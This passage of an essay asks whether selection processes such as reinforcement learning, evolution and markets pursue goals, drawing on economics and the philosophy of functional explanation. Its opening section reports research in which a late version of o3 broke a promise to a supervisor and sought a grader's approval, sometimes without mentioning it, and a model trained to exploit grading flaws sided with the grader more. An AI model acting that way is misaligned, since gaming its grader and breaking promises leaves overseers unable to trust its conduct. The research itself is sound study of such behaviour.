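A model that copies hints doesn't have to want reward any more than Turner's robot does. To find out whether a model pursues reward itself, researchers face a practical version of Fodor's problem. In a well-known experiment, a program earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of a game level. The program learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin, but the two behaviors looked the same as long as the coin stayed there. Similarly, a model that wants to do what its developers intend and one that wants a high grade will act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

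In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured reward-seeking in models by changing what they believed about the grader, the automatic process that scores their outputs in training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Describing the grader in the prompt would have been unreliable because models often suspect a test, so the researchers instead trained each model further on invented articles, memos and textbooks that presented the grader's preferences as established fact. None of the documents showed an AI acting on those preferences.

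They first used matters of style in computer code, such as two equivalent ways of building a list. If a model adopts the style that the grader supposedly likes, it may only have inferred that users like it too. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model. One learned that the grader prefers a style and that users (or OpenAI's leadership) prefer the alternative, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is:

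grader gap = rate of the style when the grader likes it and the rival doesn't − rate when the rival likes it and the grader doesn't

The researchers checked the method on three models they had deliberately trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps correctly indicated whom each model had learned to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. The gaps between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little. The most striking result comes from a task in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish.

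| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 percent | 24 percent | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87 percent | 9 percent | 78 points |

The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that the late version broke its promise at close to this 87 percent rate before it read any of the documents. So the documents didn't teach it to break promises, but they did make it keep them when they stated that the grader rewards honesty and that OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn a high grade.

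The late version of o3 changed its behaviour after reading about the grader, without any rounds of reward for the new behaviour. This is stronger evidence of a goal than evolution provides by passing the adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues, because a population changes its response to a drug only after many of its members have died. The result suggests that something inside o3 represents what the grader approves of. o3 may seek approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and the method doesn't distinguish these. It can also act on this representation without mentioning the grader. In related tests, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about graders in about 30 percent of cases but took actions aimed at the grader in about 40 percent.

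Training a model to cheat on tests makes the effect larger. After Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its grading, the model's grader gap rose from 33 points to 86. The gap changed far less in Kimi K2.5, which had similar training.

One reason training might sometimes produce a model that pursues the criterion, rather than a bundle of habits like the trash-grabbing rule, is that training tasks vary. A habit that works in one kind of task gains strength only there, whereas "find out what the grader wants and do it" works nearly everywhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general strategy starts with a thousandth of the weight of each narrow habit, and that each success doubles the weight of whatever produced it. After 20 successful rounds on one task, both have doubled 20 times, so the habit is still a thousand times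 stronger. If the 20 rounds are spread evenly over four tasks that need four different habits, each habit doubles only five times, while the general strategy doubles 20 times and ends up about 33 times as strong as any of the habits.

*Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy model of this question, finds the same kind of trade-off. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it is at the start. Teun van der Weij and colleagues make a similar prediction in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and test it on real training runs. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

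Turner's default seems to hold best for narrow training, and the o3 results suggest that it can fail in a large and varied training run. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the same effect. Less varied training might explain the difference, though comparing two models can't establish that. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as wanting a high reward in the current episode, and that they carry different risks.

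### Criterion, process and product

Each of these cases has a selection criterion, which is whatever determines what spreads. Having a criterion doesn't settle whether the process pursues a goal, or whether its products do. Soubki and colleagues mention a breeding experiment in which the process did have a goal, because a person ran it. From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, spotted coats and curled tails.

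| Case | Criterion of selection | Goal of the process | Goal of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober's toy | Fitting through the holes | None | None |
| Belyaev's foxes | Tameness | Tame foxes, because Belyaev wanted them | Food, safety and whatever else foxes want |
| Human evolution | Reproducing more than others | None | Food, sex, status, children and much else |
| The coin game | Collecting the coin | None in the algorithm, though its designers wanted a coin collector | Apparently, reaching the right-hand end |
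| Late version of o3 | The grader's score | None in the algorithm, though its developers wanted a capable model | In part, the grader's approval |

The criterion a process selects for, a goal of the process, and a goal of its product are three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The late version of o3 comes closest to pursuing the criterion it was selected for, but even in that case the training algorithm has no goal.

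## Whether markets maximize anything

Profit is the obvious candidate for a market's selection criterion. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian argued that profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones disappear, whatever their owners intended. A surviving firm may therefore seem to have adapted to its environment when the environment actually selected, or "adopted", it.

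Alchian required only positive profits, not maximum profits. Owners can't know in advance what a product will earn. One product may have a higher average profit but risk a heavy loss, while another is safer but earns less on average. If their ranges of possible profits overlap, it makes no sense to ask which choice maximizes profit. One will turn out to have earned more, but that doesn't help an owner choose beforehand. Firms also need to beat only their actual competitors, which Alchian compared to a race that the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs.

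To show how much an economist could predict even without assuming that people choose well, Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Travellers on the other roads soon run out of petrol, and an onlooker might call those still moving wise. If the petrol is then moved to another road, a few stranded travellers there can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed route.

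Suppose wages rise and every garment maker truthfully says that this won't affect how many people they employ. Firms that happen to use less labour and more machinery now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive. The trade becomes more mechanized even if no owner looks for savings.

Alchian took his other example, about luck, from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. Alchian reports that a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years if the players' heirs continued the game. (The usual formula gives about 80 and 8.) A player who has led for ten years by luck alone looks skilled. So we can infer little from a firm's surviving for a hundred years until we know how many firms started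 out and what risks they took.

This is a problem for some of Alchian's admirers. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory* (Manne and Zywicki, 2014) treats a firm's existence as some evidence that it is relatively efficient, and as a reason for regulators to hesitate before interfering with how it works. A firm's existence may be some evidence of its efficiency, but the example of the coin-tossers shows that this evidence can be very weak.

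Alchian thought that real owners imitate and experiment rather than act at random. They copy what successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary mark-up, and sometimes stumble on an improvement by copying badly. They also use trial and error, which he compared to a nearsighted grasshopper climbing a pile of rocks. It can reach the top of one rock, but it might have to go down first to reach the top of the pile. He offered imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. According to Levallois's *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (2008), the biology was secondary. Alchian had trained in statistics, and he added the comparison with evolution after readers of an early draft suggested it.

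### From positive profits to maximum profits

Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953. In a passage that Manne and Zywicki quote, he wrote that firms behave as if they were rationally maximizing their expected returns and knew everything they needed to do so. He compared them to expert billiard players, who don't work through equations before a shot. He argued that a business whose conduct comes close to maximizing returns will prosper and expand, whether that conduct results from calculation, habit or chance, while others lose resources.

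This goes beyond Alchian's argument, because a firm that makes a modest profit also survives. The economist Stephen Enke had tried to justify the stronger claim in 1951 by arguing that if competition is intense enough, only firms close to the optimum will break even in the long run. But his argument assumes that some firm has found the optimum and that conditions stay the same while the others fail.

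In 1964, Sidney Winter published an objection about how firms retain successful behaviour, which Tokumaru summarizes in *Innovation and Organization*. If firms acted at random, a firm that did the right thing this year would do something else next year, so its growth would not make the right thing more common. Selection needs something that lasts, and Winter proposed that it is a firm's rules of action. However, markets reward actions, and different rules can lead to the same action.

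Suppose one shirt-maker calculates the most profitable price, while another always adds 20 percent to its costs. If raising the price by 1 percent loses 6 percent of sales, a 20 percent mark-up is the most profitable. The two firms then charge the same price and grow at the same rate, so selection favors neither and both survive. If customers later become less sensitive to price, so that the same increase loses only 3 percent of sales, the most profitable mark-up rises to 50 percent. Only the first firm changes its price, so only it would pass the adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues.

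The second firm may eventually disappear if the new conditions last. But economists mostly use the as-if claim to predict how firms will respond to a change, such as a tax, and that is when the two rules lead firms to act differently. Friedman's argument is therefore most reliable for conditions that have lasted a long time.

Selection can also change the conditions it depends on. As profitable firms expand, they bid up the price of what they buy and push down the price of what they sell, and their methods may no longer be the best. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* examines Friedman's claim in a model that includes these price changes. In that model, selection favours profit maximizers if firms can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings, but it may not if firms can attract outside investment. Tokumaru also describes a 1986 simulation by Ulrich Witt in which the maximizing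 firms earned the most but were less likely to survive than firms following simpler rules. The maximizers had chosen almost exactly the best size for the demand they expected, so unexpected changes in demand hurt them more.

### Which traders survive

Financial markets are a good place to test such arguments, because theorists can work out exactly who ends up with the money. According to an old argument, traders with accurate beliefs take money from the rest, so that prices come to reflect the truth. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved a version of this for complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible event. A companion paper from the same year, *The Market Organism*, gives each trader a score:

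survival index = ln(discount factor) − belief error

belief error = sum over events of [true probability × ln(true probability / believed probability)]

The discount factor measures a trader's patience. In the simplest version of the model, it is also the share of wealth that the trader reinvests each period. The belief error is zero for a trader who has the probabilities right. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing, regardless of their attitude to risk.

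For example, suppose that the chance of a wet season is always 50 percent. Ada believes this, and Bo believes the chance is 60 percent. They start equally rich and are equally patient. The market price of a claim that pays $1 in a wet season is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, so it starts at 55 cents. A wet season multiplies the ratio of Ada's wealth to Bo's by 0.5/0.6, and a dry season multiplies it by 0.5/0.4. One season of each therefore raises the ratio by about 4 percent. After 50 of each, Ada has nearly eight times as much as Bo, and the price is about 51 cents.

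But patience can outweigh accuracy. If Ada reinvests 95 percent of her wealth each season and Bo reinvests 98 percent, her index is −0.051 and his is −0.041. Bo gradually acquires nearly all the wealth, and the market settles at the wrong price, 60 cents.

Wealth shares in this model change by the same formula as the probabilities a careful statistician would assign to rival hypotheses, so the market learns in a precise sense. But in the long run its price can be no more accurate than its most accurate trader's belief. If Ada leaves, and Bo faces an equally rich and patient trader who puts the chance of a wet season at 38 percent, the price starts at 49 cents, which is almost exactly right. Bo's error is slightly smaller than his rival's, so he wins and the price moves to 60 cents. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that selecting the most accurate trader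 removes the accuracy that comes from opposite biases cancelling out.

The result also depends on the economy's total output not growing too fast, and on markets being complete, meaning that traders can buy claims on every event. In incomplete markets, a trader who is too optimistic about future returns may save too much and so come to dominate. The traders in these models look ahead, so the market as a whole isn't blind, but none of them is trying to make prices accurate.

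### Which producers survive

Many studies have found that productive factories are more likely to stay open. But these studies usually measured output by its sales value, which mixes up how many goods a factory produces with how much it can charge for them. Suppose two factories each spend $100. One makes 12 units and sells them at $9 each, for $108. The other makes 10 units and sells them at $11.50 each, for $115. The first is better at turning materials and labour into goods, but the second makes more profit and looks more productive when output is measured by sales.

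Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, separated efficiency from profitability by studying industries in which they could observe each producer's prices and quantities. Producers that made more from the same inputs tended to charge less, while those with higher sales from the same inputs tended to charge more. Earlier work had therefore understated how much both efficiency and demand affect survival. In Sober's terms, markets select for profitability. Efficiency helps a factory survive because it is one cause of profit, but a wasteful factory can also survive if its customers have no other supplier.

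Even when competition goes with higher productivity, selection may not be the reason. Backus (2014) gave two possible explanations for why ready-mix concrete plants were more productive in more competitive markets. Competition might force unproductive plants to close, or it might make managers run their plants better. In the version published in 2020, he found no evidence that more competitive markets selected more strongly against unproductive plants, and concluded that productivity responded directly to competition.

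### Two roads

Markets select firms by profit, but even if that selection were strict, the market as a whole might not maximize anything. A traffic example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou shows what it would mean for a crowd of self-interested people to maximize or minimize something together.

Every morning, a fixed number of drivers travel to town by one of two roads. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it. As long as x is below 1, the narrow road is faster, so drivers move to it. They settle at x = 1, with everybody on the narrow road for an hour. The average time per driver is:

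total cost = x × x + (1 − x) × 1 = x² + 1 − x

This is lowest at x = 1/2, where half of the drivers take an hour, the other half take 30 minutes, and the average is 45 minutes. Drivers don't stop there because anyone who switches to the narrow road counts the time they save and ignores the delay they cause. But their choices do minimize a different quantity:

potential = x²/2 + 1 − x

When a driver switches, the potential falls in proportion to 1 − x, the time that driver saves. So every self-interested switch lowers the potential, which reaches its minimum at x = 1. The term x²/2 is the time the drivers on the narrow road would spend if each met only the traffic that had chosen the road before them. No driver experiences the potential or has any reason to care about it. Yet the traffic returns to the minimum of the potential after any disturbance, such as a day when police close the narrow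 road, so it passes Flint's test for an optimizing system.

Anyone who inferred from this reliability that traffic "wants" short journeys would make bad predictions. Dietrich Braess described the best-known case in 1968. Suppose two routes lead to town, each with one narrow and one wide stretch like those above. Drivers split evenly, and everybody takes an hour and a half. The city then builds a very fast link that lets drivers use both narrow stretches and avoid the wide ones. Everyone does so, and the journey now takes two hours. The potential has fallen from 1.25 to 1, as the theory predicts, but every driver is worse off.

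A toll can change what the traffic minimizes. If drivers on the narrow road pay a toll worth x hours, equal to the delay each of them causes, their travel time and toll together equal 2x hours. Drivers then stop switching to that road at x = 1/2. The new potential is x² + 1 − x, which is the total travel time. The traffic now does what an agent who wanted short journeys would do, because a road authority with that goal set the toll.

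### When a potential exists

Some markets have potentials too. Suppose two firms make identical shirts at a cost of $8 each. The price is $20 minus $1 for every thousand shirts the two firms make between them. If they make q₁ and q₂ thousand, each firm does best by making half of 12 minus the other's output, and they settle at 4 thousand each. Their choices maximize:

potential = 12(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂

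| Shirts made by each firm | Joint profit | Total gain to firms and customers | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 thousand | $36,000 | $54,000 | 45 |
| 4 thousand | $32,000 | $64,000 | 48 |
| 6 thousand | 0 | $72,000 | 36 |

The owners would make the most money in the first row, and owners and customers together would gain most in the last. The market settles between the two, where the potential is highest, although nobody in the market wants the potential to be high.

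Potential functions exist only in special cases. In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley worked out the general theory of games that have them. In these games, if a series of switches returns all the players to their starting choices, the gains and losses of whoever moved at each step must add up to zero. Suppose a luxury brand wants to look different from a cheap imitator, and the imitator wants to look the same. If the brand is red and the imitator is blue, the imitator turns red, the brand turns blue, the imitator turns blue, and the brand turns red again. Both firms are back where they started, but every move was a gain for the firm that made it, so this game has no potential, for the same reason as rock-paper-scissors. The two-road potential likewise relies on every driver slowing the others equally. If lorries delay cars more than cars delay lorries, the same construction no longer works.

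### A weighted sum of everyone's welfare

The best case for a market objective is the first welfare theorem. It applies if nobody can influence prices alone, people can trade everything they care about, and they affect one another only through trade. The outcome is then Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. If, in addition, people value each further unit of a good less than the one before, the market outcome also maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities:

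λ₁U₁ + λ₂U₂ + … + λₙUₙ

Here U is a person's utility, or how well off they are by their own standards, and λ is that person's weight. In 1960 Takashi Negishi showed that each person's weight is the inverse of how much one more dollar would add to their utility at the market outcome. An extra dollar usually adds less to a rich person's utility, so the rich usually get larger weights.

Suppose Ann and Ben together own 100 sacks of flour and 100 bolts of cloth, and each always spends half their wealth on flour and half on cloth. Ann owns all the flour and 60 bolts, and Ben owns the other 40 bolts. Flour and cloth then trade one for one, and Ann ends up with 80 of each and Ben with 20. This maximizes a sum in which Ann has a weight of 0.8 and Ben 0.2.

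The theorem does rule out some outcomes. On Pigou's roads, moving half of the drivers to the wide road would save the others 30 minutes without slowing anyone down, so no set of positive weights makes the actual traffic optimal. Congestion violates the theorem's condition that people affect one another only through trade.

But the weights don't behave like a goal. Suppose a flood destroys half of Ben's cloth. An agent who gave Ben a weight of 0.2 would still give him a fifth of whatever remained, which is 20 sacks and 16 bolts. In the market, he gets 12.5 sacks and 10 bolts. We can still say that the market maximizes a weighted sum, but only if we lower his weight to 0.125. The weights depend on what each person owns and what it is worth, so a loss changes them. Someone's share can also dwindle to almost nothing in an efficient market. This happens to the impatient traders in a model by Blume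 and Easley, who use the same kind of weighted sum to find out who survives.

### Many buyers and one scale of ends

A weighted sum also describes where a market can rest without implying that the market will move there. In a modified example, Ann owns 12 bolts of cloth and wants three bolts for every sack of flour, while Ben owns 12 sacks of flour and wants three sacks for every bolt. If a bolt costs the same as a sack, they want exactly 12 of each between them, and the market is in balance. If the price of cloth then doubles, Ann is richer and wants 10.3 bolts, while Ben is poorer and wants 2.4. Together they want 12.7 bolts, but only 12 exist, so the price of cloth rises again. Similarly, a fall in the price would lead to further falls. After a small disturbance, the market moves away from its balance and toward a state in which one of them has almost nothing.

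Ann and Ben each choose consistently, but no consistent person would make their combined choices. At equal prices they take 12 of each good, although they could afford 12.7 bolts and 10.6 sacks. When cloth becomes more expensive, they choose 12.7 bolts and 10.6 sacks, although they could still afford 12 of each. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the early 1970s that, setting aside prices close to zero, almost any continuous pattern of total demand can come from some group of rational consumers. The pattern need only depend on relative prices alone and make what people want to buy worth as much as what they want to sell. So even if every individual is rational, a market may not act like one rational buyer, and its prices may not settle. It would act like one if everybody spent an extra dollar in the same way, because total demand would then not depend on whether Ann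 or Ben had the dollar.

Friedrich Hayek denied on more general grounds that a market has an objective. In the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1976), he distinguished an economy in the strict sense, such as a household, a farm or a firm, from the wider order of the market. A household divides its means among its ends according to a single scale of importance, which a market doesn't have. A market lets people with different and even opposed ends help one another, since a customer who buys a shirt needn't approve of what the seller does with the money. Hayek thought this was the market's great advantage, and that people who complain about the market's priorities are wrong to assume it has any.

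Hayek's distinction fits Okasha's condition that an agent must have unity of purpose, and it allows the firms in a market to be agents. It is also compatible with the narrower claim that competition tends to remove firms with high costs. Rivals can adopt a common goal, but they need more than competition to maintain it. If the two shirt-makers agree to make 3,000 shirts each, they earn $18,000 apiece instead of $16,000. Either can then raise its own profit to $20,250 by secretly making 4,500, which cuts the other's to $13,500. The pair acts as one agent only while something stops them from cheating. Honeybee workers similarly keep their colony together by eating one another's eggs.

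## Explaining institutions by their benefits

Firms can also rely on a government to stop them from undercutting one another. In 1850 Karl Marx described the state roughly this way, as mutual insurance for the capitalist class against the workers and against its own members. England's factory laws, which limited working hours, seem to fit this description. Each mill owner could earn more by working people longer, but if every owner did so, exhausted workers would eventually cost them all money. A Marxist might therefore say that Parliament limited hours because capitalists as a class needed healthy workers.

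A functional explanation explains why something exists or persists by the benefits it brings, without naming anyone who wanted those benefits and acted to get them. The Marxist theorists Jon Elster and G. A. Cohen disagreed for years about whether such explanations are any good. Essays by both appear in *Analytical Marxism* (1986), a collection edited by the economist John Roemer.

### Elster's conditions

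In a 1983 book, Elster spelled out what a valid functional explanation would require. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025), in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, quote his conditions. The effect of an institution on some group explains the institution if and only if:

1. The institution really has that effect.
2. The effect benefits the group.
3. The people who keep the institution going don't intend the effect.
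4. The people in the group don't recognize the effect, or don't realize that the institution causes it.
5. The effect maintains the institution through a causal feedback loop that passes through the group.

Suppose that factory laws shortened working hours and mills made more money as a result. Satisfied owners then re-elected their members of Parliament without asking why business was good, and those members left the laws in place. Through this feedback loop, the benefit to owners would help explain why the laws persisted. Elster objects that Marxists usually show at most that an institution benefits capitalists, and then assume that such a loop exists.

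Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa keep the feedback loop but think it was a mistake to require that nobody intends or notices the benefit, because very few lasting practices have consequences that nobody notices, and a claim about a hidden benefit is hard to disprove. They instead require a history in which people copied an institution more often, or kept it longer, because of what it did. This seems right. If mill owners had noticed that shorter hours raised profits and had lobbied to keep them, the benefit would still explain why the laws lasted. But the goal would then belong to the owners, and we could check whether they had it.

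### Purposes without anyone who has them

In a letter of 1870, Marx called the hostility between English and Irish workers the secret of the English working class's weakness, and wrote that the ruling classes sustained this hostility through the press and the pulpit. Elster thinks the workers' situation explains the hostility better, because dominated people may feel less frustrated if they can look down on somebody else. Employers benefited from the hostility, as the police may benefit when two gangs fight, but that is no evidence that the employers started it. Elster thinks Marx couldn't believe that such a convenient result was an accident.

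Elster's other example is that when wages rise, inventions tend to save labour, which reduces the demand for workers and so holds wages down. Marxists have explained this tendency by the interests of capital. Elster replies that capital is not "a collective actor with eyes that see and hands that move". Nor does a single firm have an obvious reason to aim its research at saving labour. The economist W. E. G. Salter pointed out that when wages rise, a firm will use more of the existing kinds of machinery, until a dollar saved on machinery is worth as much to it as a dollar saved on wages. Paul David, an economic historian, suggested a mechanism that doesn't depend on the interests of capital, in which high wages push firms towards methods that use a lot of machinery, and these happen to improve fastest.

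Explanations by benefit are also easy to adjust after the fact. A cut in taxes on profits can be explained as serving capital, and a rise to pay for pensions can be explained as serving capital in the long run by keeping workers content. Elster (1979), in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, summed up the method as "heads I win, tails you lose". He added that only someone with intentions can accept a loss now for the sake of a later gain. The beneficiary can also change, since Marxists sometimes mean the ruling class and sometimes society as a whole.

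Cohen defended functional explanation but agreed with much of this. He wrote that welfare payments and legal protection for trade unions might help capitalism indirectly, but that this claim needs careful argument. Writers who never say what would count against their theory end up treating every action of the state as evidence for it. They can avoid this by naming the beneficiary and the period beforehand. For example, evidence could disprove the claim that governments repeal any law that lowers profits for five years.

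### Cohen's reply

Cohen thought Marxists needed functional explanation. Marx held that a society's economy explains its laws, but the laws also support the economy, since a factory owner with no legal right to the factory would soon lose control of it. Both claims can be true if a society has its property laws because such laws would support its economy.

Cohen worded this kind of explanation so that the cause still comes before the effect. In his version, an event occurred because the situation was already such that an event of that kind would have a certain effect, not because the effect later occurred.

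What supports such an explanation, on his view, is a consequence law, which has the form:

whenever A would bring about B, A occurs

Suppose that factories in many industries grow whenever larger factories would cut costs, and only then. Cohen thought we could reasonably conclude that factories grow because of the savings, even if we didn't know how. Managers may have planned the growth, or small factories may have gone bankrupt. He compared this to finding that insects regularly become resistant to the pesticides people use on them. Someone who had never heard of genetics could still conclude that the insects develop resistance because it protects them.

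Cohen also insisted that showing an institution is beneficial doesn't prove that the benefit explains it. He imagined ten communities on the verge of collapse for lack of a religion. A prophet visits them all, but only one accepts his teaching, because its members like his looks. The other nine perish. The surviving community needed a religion, but that need doesn't explain why it adopted one. The need does help explain why a later visitor finds only believers, just as Alchian's market "adopts" profitable firms whatever their owners intended.

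Elster's best counterexample to consequence laws comes from the historian Paul Veyne's work on Greece and Rome. The poor in those societies resigned themselves to their position, which was useful to their rulers. Where inequality was only moderate, people neither resigned themselves nor came close to revolt, so the rulers did not need them to be resigned. The law "whenever resignation would be useful to the rulers, it occurs" therefore holds. But on Veyne's account, the usefulness does not explain the resignation, because severe inequality caused both the resignation and the rulers' need for it.

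Elster also had practical objections. Capitalism may be the only case of its kind, which would make it a poor basis for a law. It is also hard to say when capitalism became the best system for developing technology, or when it will stop being the best. But he conceded that Cohen's position was hard to fault in principle. He also withdrew an earlier claim that only a complete causal story can improve a functional explanation. Researchers can strengthen one by tracing some of the steps from a benefit back to the institution, even before they find the last step.

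Justin Schwartz's *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism* (1993) argues that Cohen's reliance on laws cannot adequately account for functional explanation, and that Elster's emphasis on mechanisms provides a better defence of it, contrary to what Elster believed. Veyne's example supports Schwartz against Cohen, because only the mechanism shows which of two explanations is correct. The insect example is convincing mainly because there are many species and many pesticides, and because anyone can stop spraying and see what happens. Historians seldom have either advantage, and Cohen admitted that he had no good answer to how technology selects the economic system that suits it.

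Elster himself described part of a possible mechanism for the state. A government needs prosperous businesses to tax, and owners invest only if they expect to keep some of the return. If a government taxes profits too heavily, investment and revenue may fall until it changes course. This loop would explain why governments rarely ruin their capitalists, but not why a particular law exists, because many different laws leave businesses prosperous enough to tax. Elster compared calling such a state the servant of capital to calling a farmer the servant of the goose he keeps alive for its golden eggs.

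### Capital as a subject

Some writers have described capital as if it wanted things, although a functional explanation with a mechanism doesn't require this. In *Capital* (1867), Marx described how money buys materials and labour, returns as a larger sum when the product is sold, and is then spent the same way again. He called the value that passes through these forms an "automatic subject". The British philosopher Nick Land went further in essays he began publishing in the 1990s, describing capital as an emerging intelligence that assembles itself out of human resources over the history of capitalism.

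Elster thought that the passages where Marx seems to give capital a will of its own were left over from Hegel's philosophy of history, and ultimately from religion. Nielsen (1993), in *What is Alive and What is Dead in Marx and Marxism*, replied that Marx kept Hegel's vocabulary but not the belief that history has a purpose. On this reading, Marx was making testable claims about trends. Schwartz also rejected Elster's suggestion that functional explanation commits people to strange collective beings. He thought the objection relied on an individualism so strict that it would eliminate social phenomena.

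These replies defend Marx by giving up the literal reading of "automatic subject". The growth of capital also has a simpler explanation. Owners who reinvest more of their income gain a larger share of wealth, as patient traders do in Blume and Easley's model. Most wealth may therefore end up with people who make it grow, even though wealth has no preference about who owns it.

For capital to be intelligent, as Land claims, it would also have to represent its situation and choose means to its ends. Firms and investment funds do this, but each does it for its own profit, often at the expense of the others. Calling them all one intelligence implies that they will sacrifice their own profits for the growth of capital as a whole, and competition gives them no reason to.

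### How faithfully firms copy

If nobody acts on a benefit, selection is the most likely way for it to keep an institution going. Whether selection can do this depends on how well traits last. The simple form of the Price equation assumes that they last perfectly, and the full form adds a correction:

change in average trait = covariance(relative fitness, trait) + average of (relative fitness × change in trait from parent to offspring)

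A firm's "offspring" is whatever carries on its business in the next period, which may be a new company or the same firm a year later.

Suppose all firms start out the same size, and half have a trait that makes them grow by 10 percent while the others stay the same size. If firms copy the trait perfectly, the correction is zero and the trait's share of business rises from 50 to 52.4 percent, as the fitter type's share did in the population with fitnesses of 1.0 and 1.1.

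Now suppose the inheritance slope is only 0.2. This slope measures how much more likely a successor is to have the trait if its parent had it. If nothing else biases the copying, 60 percent of the successors of firms with the trait have it, compared with 40 percent of other firms' successors. The trait's new share is 0.524 × 0.6 + 0.476 × 0.4, or 50.5 percent. In the equation, growth adds 2.4 percentage points and poor copying subtracts 1.9.

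The gap widens if the process repeats, because poor copying keeps pulling the share back towards half.

| Inheritance slope | Share after one round | Share after ten rounds | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4 percent | 72 percent | 100 percent |
| 0.9 | 52.1 percent | 63 percent | 68 percent |
| 0.2 | 50.5 percent | 50.6 percent | 50.6 percent |

With a slope of 0.2, selection never stops favouring the trait but has almost no lasting effect.

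Yudkowsky's *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) in effect argues that the slope for companies is low. It adds that even if companies copied themselves as exactly as DNA does, they would have evolved for at most ten generations so far.

The usual reply is that firms have other kinds of heredity. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that a firm's routines, its regular ways of doing things, act like genes. A bank that approves loans by a fixed procedure will probably use the same procedure next year, and in more branches if it has grown, without having to found another bank. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky over short periods, since the slope from one year to the next may well be 0.9 or higher. But a yearly slope of 0.9 shrinks to about 0.12 over twenty years, so selection does little to favor a routine that pays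 off only after decades.

Firms also imitate one another. In the example with perfect copying, if one in twenty of the firms without the trait adopts it each round, imitation adds another 2.4 points, as much as the difference in growth does. But real firms may imitate less often than this. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post objected that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control despite decades of effort to promote it.

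Imitation may also spread traits other than efficiency. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa describe research showing that organizations often adopt procedures because they look respectable, which helps attract staff, grants and contracts. The procedures spread because of a real benefit, but a manager defending them would cite a different one.

Elster doubted that selection explains much in society, even where practices are copied accurately, because conditions usually change faster than institutions can adapt. His doubt is justified when the differences between practices are small. Even with perfect copying, a rare trait that adds 10 percent to yearly growth needs almost a century to take over a trade, and few trades stay the same for that long. Selection can work much faster when a practice is ruinous, because firms that use it can go bankrupt.

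Selection among firms can plausibly maintain simple routines that strongly affect profit and vary from firm to firm. Selection among states is a poor explanation for national laws, because there are only about two hundred states, they rarely disappear, and when they do, their factory laws are seldom the reason. A law's benefits are more likely to keep it in force through voters, lobbyists and officials who know about the benefits or respond to their results.

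### What a claim of favouring requires

Someone who says that a system favours an outcome, for example that capitalism favours weak trade unions, should be able to show the following:

- **Who benefits, and when.** The claim should name the group and the period before anyone looks at the results.
- **What happened otherwise.** There should be cases with strong unions, and firms or governments in those cases should have done worse by the chosen measure.
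- **How the benefit feeds back.** Firms with weak unions might grow faster, rivals might copy them, or employers might lobby for laws against unions. If employers did it deliberately, the goal is theirs.
- **Whether the effect lasts.** Firms must keep or copy the practice long enough for the advantage to add up, and conditions must not change first.
- **Why nothing else explains both.** A decline in manufacturing, for instance, could weaken unions and raise profits without either causing the other.

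## Foresight and the limits of blind search

Elster's remark that only someone with intentions can accept a loss now for a later gain is part of a longer argument about the limits of natural selection. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster compares two imaginary machines. A local maximizer receives small random changes and keeps each one that immediately improves it. A global maximizer can also turn down an improvement to wait for a better one, or accept a change for the worse because it leads to something better. Elster argues that natural selection works like a local maximizer, whereas people can maximize globally.

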